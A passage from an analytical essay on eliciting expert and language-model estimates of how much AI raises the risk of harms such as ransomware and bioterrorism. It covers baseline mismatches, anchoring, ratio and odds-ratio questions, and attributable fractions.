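Mismatched ranges can also exaggerate uplift. If the baseline is 8, 10, 12 and the estimate with AI is 1, 10, 100, the mean rises from 10 to 23.5 although the best guess is still 10. This may have affected the human panel in the small-company ransomware scenario, whose estimates of total damage had heavier tails for more capable AI. An expert who thinks AI makes extreme losses more likely should expect more damage on average, but an expert who gives a wide range only because the question is hard will raise the mean just as much.

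The published ranges for the small-company scenario suggest that analysts have to check each factor separately for this. For the number of criminal groups, the 95th percentile is 40 times the 5th in the baseline, but only 16 times the 5th in the simulated experts' estimates for current AI. For attempts per group, the ratio rises from 6.7 to 8.3.

Even fitting distributions can produce a difference. The researchers didn't ask for new estimates of any step that already had a success rate of at least 85%. One such step is getting stolen data out of the victim's network. Its most likely success rate is 85% in the baseline table and 91% in the table of results with AI. Nobody estimated that six-point rise, which probably arose when software fitted a curve to three numbers and located its peak. If the baseline simulation used the same fitting, the rise would cancel out when the simulations are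 compared, but it would still appear when a reader compares the two tables.

### When respondents use a different baseline

Because the experts in the human panel estimated only the value with AI, the measured ratio is

the expert's own ratio × (the expert's own baseline / the supplied baseline).

The expert who answered with a third of the supplied baseline may have thought that baseline far too high, though Murray and colleagues suspect the expert ignored it. If the expert's own baseline was a fifth of the supplied one, the answer would mean an uplift of 1.67.

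Another expert gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI capability. The expert may have been inattentive, or may have concluded that AI makes no difference to that factor. Several panel members argued, for instance, that ransom size depends on the victim's policies and finances. Any difference between such a constant answer and the supplied baseline still counts as uplift.

Figures from this panel in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) suggest the problem went beyond one or two people. The table gives the nine experts' average first-round answers.

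| Factor | Supplied baseline | With AI that solves only the easiest tasks | With AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 22 | 52 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 354 | 524 |

The supplied baseline already allows for AI too weak to solve the easiest task, so the step to the first level of capability is small. Yet the experts' average estimate of the number of groups more than doubles at that step. Their average for the strongest AI is 5.2 times the baseline, but only 2.4 times their average for the first level. Some of the initial jump may be a real effect of AI, and one high answer can distort an average of nine. But part of it probably comes from experts who thought there was more crime to begin with than the researchers did.

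#### A question with two possible baselines

Lorenz and Fritz also put the questions from this scenario to two panels of five simulated experts, one running on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels' estimates of the average ransom were far below the baseline. The worksheet listed an average of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%, which together imply an average of $165,000 across all victims. The human experts had taken $550,000 as the baseline, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000.

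The researchers then reworded the question to specify victims who pay. These are the median first-round answers from the GPT-5.1 panel.

| Wording | With the weakest AI | With the strongest AI | Strongest, relative to $550,000 | Strongest, relative to the figure most respondents started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $180,000 | $220,000 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| Reworded | $575,000 | $700,000 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

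The panel's opinion of AI hardly changed, but the measured effect changed from a 60% decrease to a 27% increase. Discussion had not corrected the misreading. In the Claude panel, the only respondent to start from $550,000 saw that the others had given much lower figures, decided it was an outlier, and cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000.

Readers can make the same mistake. Murray and colleagues list a baseline ransom of $165,000 in one table and a most likely ransom with current AI of about $627,000 in another. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 3.8-fold uplift, but the comparable baseline is $550,000, which gives a 1.14-fold uplift. They also single out the ransom payment when explaining why damage fell in the large-company scenario, so a similar misreading may have contributed to that fall. This is only a guess, because Lorenz and Fritz reran only the small-company scenario.

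Human experts misread questions too. The team at SaferAI, Murray's organisation, said that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. The team was discussing *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of this work, with critics who would rather ask experts for the total damage directly.

### How the first answer affects the second

Asking the same person both questions in clear wording removes these mismatches but introduces others. Psychologists have studied four relevant effects, mostly by asking people everyday questions.

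#### Anchoring

In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a baseline is relevant to p1, so experts have good reason to start from it, but they may adjust too little.

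Anchoring on p0 shrinks the gap between an expert's two estimates. Suppose an expert would have answered 0.3% and then 1.5%, but anchoring pulls the second answer a third of the way toward the first on a logarithmic scale. The second answer becomes 0.88%, and the ratio falls from 5 to 2.9.

Anchoring also makes the errors in p0 and p1 more alike. If the errors were independent and equally large, this amount of anchoring would raise their correlation from 0 to 0.45. The higher correlation doesn't bring a gain in precision, because anchoring reduces every expert's ln R by a third, shrinking the real effect and the noise by the same proportion. The number of experts who get the sign wrong therefore stays the same.

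Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether a reviewer would accept any baseline they showed him. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person. It also didn't establish whether a reviewer who rejects a number still gives a replacement too close to it. The researchers acknowledge in their cyber study that a finished baseline model may bias the experts who review it.

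#### Joint and separate evaluation

People judge two things differently when they see them side by side than when they see only one. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked how much people would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller or $20 for the larger. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot unless they have another dictionary to compare it with.

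A yearly risk of 0.3% is also hard to judge by itself. Experts who see both situations, with and without AI, will focus on the difference, so joint evaluation usually produces a wider gap than asking separate groups. It also makes the errors in the two estimates more similar, because an expert makes the same assumptions about attackers and defences for both.

Murray and colleagues showed the human panel all the benchmark tasks at once, and the panel's estimates of total damage rose steadily with task difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task, which is a mistake, since they knew that an AI able to do that task could also do all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the panel's estimates may have risen steadily because its members saw the tasks together.

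#### Rounding and very small probabilities

Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) told different groups that the chance of a deadly accident at a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally risky. People became more sensitive to the differences in probability when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar risks.

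This kind of insensitivity shrinks the gap between the two estimates. An expert to whom 0.3% and 0.4% both mean "very unlikely" may give the same number with and without the model. The errors in the two answers are then closely related, but the answers contain no information about the uplift.

Rounding can shrink or inflate the gap between the two estimates. Suppose an expert rounds to the nearest of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Beliefs of 0.35% without the AI and 0.45% with it both become 0.5%, so the increase disappears. Beliefs of 0.25% and 0.35% become 0.1% and 0.5%, so a 1.4-fold increase becomes fivefold because one belief is rounded down and the other up. Asking for "how many in 100,000" helps because people are not drawn to whole percentages, though they may still choose round numbers.

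#### Two questions seem to call for two answers

Respondents also draw conclusions from being asked a question. Fritz Strack, Norbert Schwarz and Michaela Wänke (1991) had students rate their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The answers correlated at 0.96 when the questions seemed to belong to unrelated questionnaires, but at 0.75 when they came together in one, apparently because students assumed that nobody would ask the same thing twice.

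An expert who has just given p0 and then reads about a powerful AI system may likewise assume that the organisers expect a change, and nearly everyone will know that the expected change is an increase. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its survey as asking how the risk of an epidemic "would change" under various AI capabilities. Some participants in the Cybench pilot felt a pull towards higher answers, which may be another example.

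This effect inflates the gap between p0 and p1. The expert still starts from p0, so both answers share its error, but p1 also has an upward bias that the whole panel may share. Anchoring shrinks the gap, and the answers alone don't show which effect was stronger.

### Simulated experts as respondents

Language models are attractive as respondents because they are cheaper and faster than human panels. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a human panel for one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Lorenz and Fritz put the same scenario to their GPT-5.1 panel in 11 minutes for $11.

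The simulated experts of Murray and colleagues gave probabilities that were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The totals sometimes differed by more than tenfold.

Lorenz and Fritz found that how cautious simulated experts are depends heavily on the underlying model. These are the final medians for an AI system that solves the hardest tasks.

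| Respondents | Criminal groups (baseline 10) | Attempts per group (baseline 200) | Implied increase in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 6-fold |
| Five simulated experts, GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 4-fold |
| Five simulated experts, Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 79-fold |

Both models' written reasons included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and the limited number of places in criminal organisations. The models differed on how much a very capable AI would help people get past these obstacles, and the written reasons don't show why.

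The spread within a simulated panel is a poor indicator of this. Before discussion, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts, and discussion removes most of their already small disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread before discussion and by the disagreement between models.

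Another weakness is that individual ranges are too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated experts to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the true scores are known. The best guesses from the two strongest models were off by about 5 or 6 points on average, but across the models and benchmarks, the ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. One would expect this pattern from the espionage result.

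An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but human experts too vary in how consistently they do this. Murray and colleagues measured how strongly the width of each expert's range correlated with the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8 for the nine people, with a mean of 0.38. The simulated experts were less consistent on average.

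### Collecting both estimates in the same way

The most useful precaution is to get p0 and p1 from the same expert. Each expert's uplift estimate then doesn't depend on whether they accept someone else's baseline. The biorisk survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this. Cyber researchers could do the same by showing experts the crime data and then asking for their own p0. They could still use the data to set the level of crime in the final model.

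Both answers also need to use the same unit, cover the same victims, give the same kind of range with the same stated confidence, and be fitted by the same procedure. This would have prevented the ransom misreading and probably much of the fall in the espionage scenario. With simulated experts, an analyst can easily do this by giving the model the same prompt with and without AI and comparing the two outputs, instead of comparing one output with a baseline from elsewhere. If the model's ranges are too narrow in both cases, much of the error cancels.

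Asking an expert both questions in one session keeps their knowledge and assumptions constant, but it increases anchoring and gives a stronger hint that the answers should differ. Waiting some weeks between the questions weakens both effects, but the expert may read new reports in the meantime. A language model can answer the second question in a fresh session, without access to the first, but its two answers may then be based on different kinds of attacker.

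Randomizing the order of the questions makes order effects measurable, though it doesn't remove them from anyone's answers. If answers from experts who give p0 first imply a ratio of 3, and answers from those who give p1 first imply 2, order alone accounts for a factor of 1.5. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 2.4, is a fair summary if neither order is more trustworthy. The order can't be randomized when the organizers supply the baseline, because every expert then sees p0 first.

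Asking experts the same question twice measures the noise in their answers. If an expert estimates p0 at 0.2% and an hour later at 0.3%, that is a 1.5-fold "uplift" with no AI involved. Suppose that across a panel, the natural logarithm of the ratio between first and second answers has a standard deviation of 0.4. A single expert's R would then have to exceed about 2.2 to be distinguishable from noise, and the average of twenty experts about 1.2. Experts may remember their first answer, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

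Repeating a simulated panel is also useful. Lorenz and Fritz asked one about the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, then asked again after adding recent observations to the briefing. The medians fell by 11% to 28%. A larger panel with the original briefing had given almost the same answers as the first, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Without that comparison, readers could not have told how much of the fall was due to the new evidence.

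Repeating a question can't reveal a bias that affects only p1, such as the feeling that the second answer ought to be higher. To detect such a bias, the organisers can add a question about an AI system that should make no difference, for example one that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task. If the panel still puts the risk 20% above its own baseline, the question itself probably raises the other estimates by a similar proportion.

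## Asking experts for the ratio

An expert can estimate the uplift ratio R directly, by saying how many times as likely the AI model makes a harm, instead of estimating the harm's probability with and without the model. The published ratios discussed so far all came from dividing one estimate by another. For example, in their cyber study, Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the same probability in the baseline.

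A ratio computed from two estimates is affected by the errors in both, and its uncertainty depends on how those errors are correlated, which organisers seldom ask about. Hemming, Chilton and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*, faced this problem in a British trial in which pharmacists helped doctors' practices avoid prescribing errors. They told 15 experts the existing error rate and asked how much it would change in practices with a pharmacist's help and in practices without it. For one kind of error, the experts on average expected the rate to fall by 40% with help and 17% without.

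The researchers calculated an odds ratio (defined below) of 0.74 from these answers. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to R. The 95% interval was 0.59 to 0.95 if the high ends of an expert's two ranges belonged together, but 0.34 to 1.63 if the high end of one could go with the low end of the other. Only the first interval excludes 1 (no effect), though both come from the same answers. Asking each expert for a range for the ratio itself would have removed the ambiguity.

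### The argument for a direct question

The argument for asking for the ratio R is that experts may know how AI changes a task without knowing how often anyone attempts it. A biologist who has watched students work with a chatbot may have a fair idea of whether it doubles their success rate, but no idea how many people want to start an epidemic. If so, two experts who disagree about p0 can still agree about R. The argument also assumes that an expert's error in R has little to do with the error in p0, whereas errors in p0 and p1 are usually correlated. An analyst could then multiply R from one source by p0 from another without estimating an error correlation.

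#### Do experts know the effect better than the level?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where statisticians sometimes record doctors' opinions about a treatment before a trial begins. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) did this in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* for a blood vessel disease that affects about one child in a million. Fifteen specialists estimated how many patients would go into remission within six months on the standard drug. Separately, they judged how a newer drug would compare. The researchers treated the two judgments as independent and used them to calculate the remission rate on the newer drug.

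The specialists were much surer of how the two drugs compared than of how well the standard drug worked. Their joint opinion about the standard drug was only as precise as data from 5 patients, with a most likely remission rate of 70% and a 90% interval from 30% to 91%. Their opinion about the relative effect was as precise as data from 39 patients on each drug. On the odds scale, the interval for the standard drug spans a factor of about 24, while the interval for the relative effect spans a factor of about 5 by a rough calculation.

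However, nobody had published a randomized trial of treatments for children with this disease, and the planned trial would have only about 20 patients on each drug. The specialists were therefore claiming to know more about the relative effect than they could learn from the trial, even after lowering their certainty when they saw it expressed as a number of patients. Before the group reached its joint opinion, one specialist put the chance that the newer drug was better at 63%, and another put it at 10%.

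Medical researchers often misjudge effects. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed 740 trial leaders and found that they were too optimistic about their own trials (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*). *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* reports preliminary results from 45 trials in childhood cancer. In 33 of the trials, patients on the existing treatment did better than the planners had assumed, and in 13 of those 33 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The planners also seem to have misjudged the effects, since 36 trials aimed to show that a new treatment was better, but the median difference between new and old was zero.

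The simulated experts of Lorenz and Fritz provide a little evidence that, for AI, the ratio is far more stable than the level. Clarifying the ransom question more than tripled their estimates, but the ransom with the strongest AI remained 1.22 times the ransom with the weakest. A stable ratio from one respondent may still be inaccurate, since two language models disagreed widely about how much AI would increase the number of attacks.

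The premise is also more plausible for a single task than for a whole harm. Nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's bioterrorism scenario came from more people deciding to try, and a laboratory biologist has no special knowledge of that. It therefore makes sense to ask people who know each step for its ratio, then multiply the ratios.

#### Does disagreement about the baseline drop out?

Experts who disagree about the baseline risk can still agree on the ratio if AI multiplies the risk by the same factor whatever the baseline is. If AI adds a fixed amount instead, asking for the ratio can create disagreement. Suppose two experts agree that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to a yearly risk. The one who puts the risk without AI (p0) at 0.1% will state a ratio of 3, and the one who puts it at 0.4% will state 1.5.

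In Righetti's hypothetical trial, a gain of 10 percentage points is an elevenfold increase from his baseline of 1%, but the same gain would be a threefold increase from 5% and a 101-fold increase from 0.1%. Experts who derive R from such a trial also have to assume a baseline, and they will disagree about R if they disagree about the baseline.

Experts who use the same baseline may still disagree a great deal about AI's effect. In the Cybench pilot, the final answers for the fourth exercise implied ratios from 1.3 to 2.4.

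Asking for the ratio directly is most useful when experts don't believe the baseline that the organisers supply, because their disagreement with it is then not counted as uplift. It may also expose mistakes. The cyber expert who answered with a third of the baseline would have had to state a ratio below 1, and would probably have noticed if it was a mistake.

#### Are the baseline and the ratio independent?

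O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, treats two quantities as independent for an expert if learning the value of one wouldn't change the expert's opinion about the other. His example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from his home. An organiser can test this with AI experts by asking whether they would change their ratio if the baseline turned out to be twice as high.

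O'Hagan co-developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts meet and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them. When quantities depend on each other, he describes replacing them with quantities that experts consider independent. He calls this technique elaboration and had covered it at length in *Probabilistic uncertainty specification* (2012). *Review of SEE guidelines*, which compares advice on structured expert elicitation, includes similar recommendations.

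O'Hagan's main example closely resembles an uplift ratio. British health planners wanted to know how many long-term illnesses people over 85 would have in 2035. Experts estimated only the percentage change in the rate of illness per thousand people. The planners took the 2012 rate from existing data and the future population from official projections, and multiplied the three.

In a model of AI risk, whether p0 and R are independent depends on why p0 is uncertain. In Righetti's model, correcting the chance that a release becomes an epidemic doesn't change R, but correcting the number of biologists does. If there were twice as many biologists as he assumed, an analyst who corrected p0 but kept the old R would estimate 1.7 percentage points of added risk, whereas the corrected model gives 1.1.

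If the two quantities are not independent, experts can estimate one conditional on the other. The fourth version of O'Hagan's *SHELF* materials includes templates for this "extension method". In the AI case, an expert might give one ratio for a baseline of 0.1% and another for 1%. O'Hagan warns that conditional judgments are appreciably harder, and adds that there is essentially no research on which judgments about two quantities experts make most reliably.

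When an expert's p1 is the product of p0 and R, independent errors in p0 and R produce highly correlated errors in p0 and p1. The correlation is 0.95 if the log standard deviation is 1.1 for p0 and 0.35 for R. An expert who consistently thinks of the risk with AI as a multiple of the baseline would therefore give a usable ratio whether asked for the ratio or for both probabilities. Asking for the ratio directly helps experts who don't think this way when asked for both probabilities, and it helps analysts who have a better source for p0 than the panel.

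### From the ratio to the added harm

Since p1 = R × p0, the added risk is

D = p1 − p0 = R × p0 − p0 = p0 × (R − 1).

Suppose experts know that R is exactly 5, but p0 could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3% a year. If the harm would kill 100,000 people, the results are as follows.

| p0 | p1 | D (points) | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.12 | 120 |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1,200 |
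| 3% | 15% | 12 | 12,000 |

The hundredfold uncertainty in p0 becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in D. Asking experts for the ratio moves the uncertainty into the baseline without removing it, and for an unprecedented epidemic, experts will probably have to estimate the baseline too.

More work on the ratio may be of little use when the baseline is much more uncertain. Suppose the ratio, R, has a central value of 5 and a 90% range of 3 to 8.3, while the baseline probability, p0, has a 90% range of 0.03% to 3%. If their errors are independent, the baseline accounts for about 93% of the variance in ln D, where D is the added probability. Learning R exactly would narrow the 90% range for D only from about 0.11–13 percentage points to 0.12–12. An organiser with money for one more study should spend it on the baseline, unless the decision depends only on R.

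#### Small ratios

The factor R − 1 makes D very sensitive to small errors in R when R is near 1. The table shows the effect on D if an expert overstates R by 10%.

| True R | Stated R | Resulting error in D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | +12.5% |
| 2 | 2.2 | +20% |
| 1.2 | 1.32 | +60% |
| 1.05 | 1.155 | +210% |

For small errors, the percentage error in D is the percentage error in R multiplied by R / (R − 1). An expert who understated a ratio of 1.05 by 10% would give 0.945, which would imply that AI reduces the harm. Asking for the ratio therefore doesn't solve the problem of detecting a small uplift. People might judge a change from 100 successful attacks to 105 better than a change from 0.3% to 0.315%, but they still have to notice a 5% increase.

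### Zero baselines and ceilings

R is undefined if p0 is zero. Besides loss of control, this can happen with ordinary crimes that AI makes possible for new groups of people. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no amateur attempts this today, there are no attackers or attempts to multiply, so the analyst has to estimate absolute numbers for the world with AI. If the baseline is just above zero, the ratio is defined but can easily mislead. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is a thousandfold increase, yet D is only about 0.0001 percentage points.

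A high baseline limits how large R can be. Because p1 can't exceed 100%, R can't exceed 1 / p0, which is only 1.18 for a step that succeeds 85% of the time without AI. This is why Murray and colleagues consider it hardly worth estimating uplift where the baseline is very high. The limit also means that one value of R can't describe AI's effect on both easy and hard steps.

Statisticians often use the odds ratio to avoid this ceiling. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is

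OR = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)].

Solving for p1 gives

p1 = OR × p0 / (1 − p0 + OR × p0),

which stays below 100% for any baseline below 100%. The next table applies an odds ratio of 5 to several baselines.

| p0 | p1 | R | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.48% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 36% | 3.6 | 26 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 | 33 |
| 85% | 97% | 1.1 | 12 |

For rare harms, the odds ratio and R are nearly the same, but for single steps in an attack they can differ a lot. In the Cybench pilot, a rise from 25% to 55% has an R of 2.2 and an odds ratio of 3.7. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for R would put p1 at 92% instead of 55%. Odds ratios also don't multiply along a chain of steps as R does. If two steps each succeed half the time and AI multiplies the odds of each by 5, the probability of completing both rises from 25% to 69%. That is an odds ratio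 of 6.8 for the pair, whereas multiplying the two odds ratios would give 25.

Odds ratios are also unfamiliar to most people. In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications on expert opinion in clinical trials. They note that statisticians often prefer the log odds ratio because it suits a normal distribution, but that clinicians may find it easier to state a difference between two probabilities.

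Hampson and colleagues avoided this by asking for the chances that the newer drug was superior and that it was inferior, then calculating a distribution for the odds ratio from the answers. A similar approach could work for R. Suppose an expert sees a 70% chance that AI at least doubles the number of successful attacks and a 20% chance that it raises the number at least fivefold. A lognormal distribution that fits both answers has a median of 2.8 and a 90% range from 0.9 to 8.6. The expert never has to name a ratio, and can see from the lower limit, which is below 1, that these answers allow for AI having no effect.

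### How people express a multiple

Some people take "three times more likely" to mean a ratio of 3, and others take it to mean an increase of three times the baseline, which is a ratio of 4. The second reading makes D 50% larger. Asking "how many times as likely" is clearer. The PINCER researchers illustrated their method with an expert who expects errors to fall by 50% with a pharmacist's help and by 20% without it. They divided 50 by 20 and called the result, 2.5, the relative risk. But the remaining errors would be 50% and 80% of the original number, so the relative risk is 50 divided by 80, or 0.625.

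People also tend to choose convenient multipliers. When Righetti had to infer how AI would change an input, he multiplied it by either two or ten. An expert who believes that R is 3 but rounds it to 2 halves D, and one who rounds it to 5 doubles D. In a cybercrime model with four factors, rounding each from 1.5 up to 2 raises the total increase from about 5-fold to 16-fold. If the question is instead how many attacks would succeed with AI for every 100 that succeed without it, answers such as 130 or 170 feel more natural.

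Verbal comparisons are a poor substitute for numerical ratios. In *How Much More Probable is "Much More Probable"?* (2013), 19 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation matched 747 pairs of probabilities to eight phrases, such as "quite a bit less". The results suggest that these phrases don't correspond to constant odds ratios. An analyst therefore can't apply one multiplier for "quite a bit more likely" to every baseline.

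Fixed rating scales cause a different problem by capping large answers. Psychologists often ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* gives the example of lung cancer, which affects about 6% of the British population. If people knew for certain whether they would get it, the 6% would choose +3 and the rest might choose −1. The average would be −0.76, which looks like widespread optimism even though everybody is right. The scale has no number high enough to balance the many slightly negative answers. A panel rating AI's effect on such a scale would have the same problem if most experts expected a slight decrease and a few expected a hundredfold increase.

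Numbers in the question can also influence the answers. In about ten training courses, O'Hagan asked participants how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and how likely that more than 2 million were. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. The PINCER researchers told their experts that the trial could detect a 50% fall in errors with help and a 10% fall without, which may have drawn the answers towards those figures. For the same reason, organisers of an AI elicitation should avoid offering "twice" or "ten times" as examples.

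### Comparisons of question formats

Morgan and colleagues found no formal framework for eliciting expert opinion in clinical trials, and mixed evidence about what experts find easiest. In one study they reviewed, experts had little difficulty stating differences in response rates. In another, experts preferred to judge hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in two groups. In a third, researchers asked about each treatment separately, drew 100,000 pairs of values from each expert's two distributions and calculated a relative risk from each pair. If the draws are independent, this method treats an expert's errors about the two treatments as unrelated and may greatly overstate the uncertainty in the ratio. These studies provide more evidence about which questions experts are willing to answer than about which answers are accurate.

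When probabilities are very small, the format of the question can change the answer more than any plausible effect of AI would. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which is 750,000 times smaller. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and also gave different examples, so either change could be responsible. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but added that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a smaller format effect, with people sometimes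 giving lower estimates when they answered with a frequency than with a percentage.

If a format shifts p0 and p1 by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. That would be a good reason to ask for the ratio directly, and a commenter on the institute's plan to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested comparative judgments. But none of these studies concerns harm from AI. Nobody seems to have asked one group of experts for an AI uplift ratio and a similar group for p0 and p1, and then checked which came closer to a measured result.

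## Asking experts for the added harm directly

An organiser can also ask experts directly for the absolute uplift, D, instead of the ratio or the two levels. An expert might be able to judge a small addition to a risk while knowing little about the total. In the earlier case, a model raises a yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.4%, and experts' errors have a log standard deviation of ln 3. When experts estimate the two levels with independent errors, 43% of them get the sign of D wrong. If they could estimate the added 0.1 percentage points with errors of the same relative size, 90% of answers would fall between about 0.016 and 0.61 percentage points, which is a wide range but includes only answers with the right sign.

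The question can take several forms.

| What the expert estimates | Question | Route to D |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability | In 1,000 years like this one, how many more would see the harm because of the model? | The answer is D |
| Share of events | Of 100 such harms in a world with the model, how many would not have happened without it? | Share × p1, minus the probability of harm that the model prevents |
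| Added attempts | How many extra attempts would the model lead to each year, and what share would succeed? | Extra attempts × success rate, for rare harms |

Even an expert who makes no mistakes can give different figures with these methods, because the questions don't all cover the same effects of AI.

### Harm caused and harm prevented

AI can prevent harm as well as cause it. A company might use a model to fix a flaw before criminals find it, or an attacker might waste months on the model's bad advice. D is therefore a net figure:

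D = probability of a harm that AI causes − probability of a harm that AI prevents.

Harms that would happen either way are part of both p0 and p1, so they cancel. The table shows three situations, each with a p0 of 0.2% and a p1 of 0.5%.

| In 1,000 years | AI prevents nothing | AI prevents some harm | AI prevents all the harm there would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with or without AI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
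| Harm only with AI (caused) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Harm only without AI (prevented) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Net addition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of harms with AI that AI caused | 60% | 80% | 100% |

In the last column, AI causes harm in 0.5% of years and prevents it in 0.2%, so D is 0.3 percentage points. But an expert who considers each harm in the world with AI and asks "would it have happened without AI?" will answer no every time and arrive at 0.5 percentage points. The expert misses the prevented harms because they don't happen in that world. Investigators of real incidents have the same problem, since an attack that AI prevented leaves no incident to investigate.

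Deciding whether to release a model requires the net figure, but the two parts are still worth asking for separately. If the 0.2% comes from defenders' use of the model and the 0.5% from criminals' use, a company that could give only defenders access would lower the risk instead of raising it.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for the share of cases due to an exposure. They call it the attributable fraction:

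(R − 1) / R = (p1 − p0) / p1.

R is 2.5 in all three columns of the table, so the attributable fraction is 60% in each, but the share that AI caused ranges from 60% to 100%. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a version of this mix-up as a common fallacy, in which people read a fraction calculated from incidence rates as the probability that an exposure contributed to a particular case.

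*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the formula gives the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure if the exposure never prevents a case and the exposed and unexposed groups don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome. If only the second condition holds, the attributable fraction is a lower limit on that share, and the upper limit is usually 100%. The formula can therefore understate AI's role considerably. With a ratio of 1.25, AI could have caused anywhere from 20% to 100% of the attacks in a world with AI.

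Some courts have required proof that an exposure at least doubled a risk before accepting that it caused a particular person's illness. A doubling corresponds to an attributable fraction of 50%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives the example of a lawsuit over silicone breast implants. Tian and Pearl point out that this test is conservative if the groups are comparable, because the true share of cases caused by the exposure must exceed half when the risk more than doubles but may also exceed half when it doesn't.

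If the groups aren't comparable, the error can go the other way. Suppose 40% of attempts by criminals who use AI succeed, against 20% of attempts by those who don't. The attributable fraction is 50%. But suppose the AI users are more skilled and would have succeeded in 30% of their attempts without AI. If AI never causes an attempt to fail, only a quarter of their successes are due to AI. Experts who estimate p0 and p1 for the same attackers avoid this error.

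#### Harm that AI only brings forward

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found that textbooks used "attributable fraction" for several different quantities. They distinguished excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure, from cases in which the exposure played any causal role, including making the disease appear sooner.

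In one example, 24 people in a group of former military personnel exposed to radiation get leukaemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation made every case appear five years early, it played a role in all 24, but 18 would have occurred within the 20 years anyway. If it instead caused six new cases and didn't affect the others, it played a role in only six. In both situations, six of the 24 cases are excess, so the attributable fraction is 25%, and a larger study couldn't be used to tell the two situations apart.

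AI could speed up attacks in a similar way. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year, and AI lets them carry out each one up to three months sooner. The first year would have 125 attacks instead of 100, so the attributable fraction would be 20%. The first four years would have 425 instead of 400, so the fraction would be 6%, even though AI hastened nearly every attack. Greenland and Robins consider excess cases the right measure for many planning and policy questions, but recommend measuring the change in timing directly when timing matters. It may matter a great deal for AI, since an attack that comes a year early may meet weaker defences. A question about added harm should therefore specify a deadline, such as "by the end of 2027", and organisers can ask separately how much sooner AI would make an attack possible.

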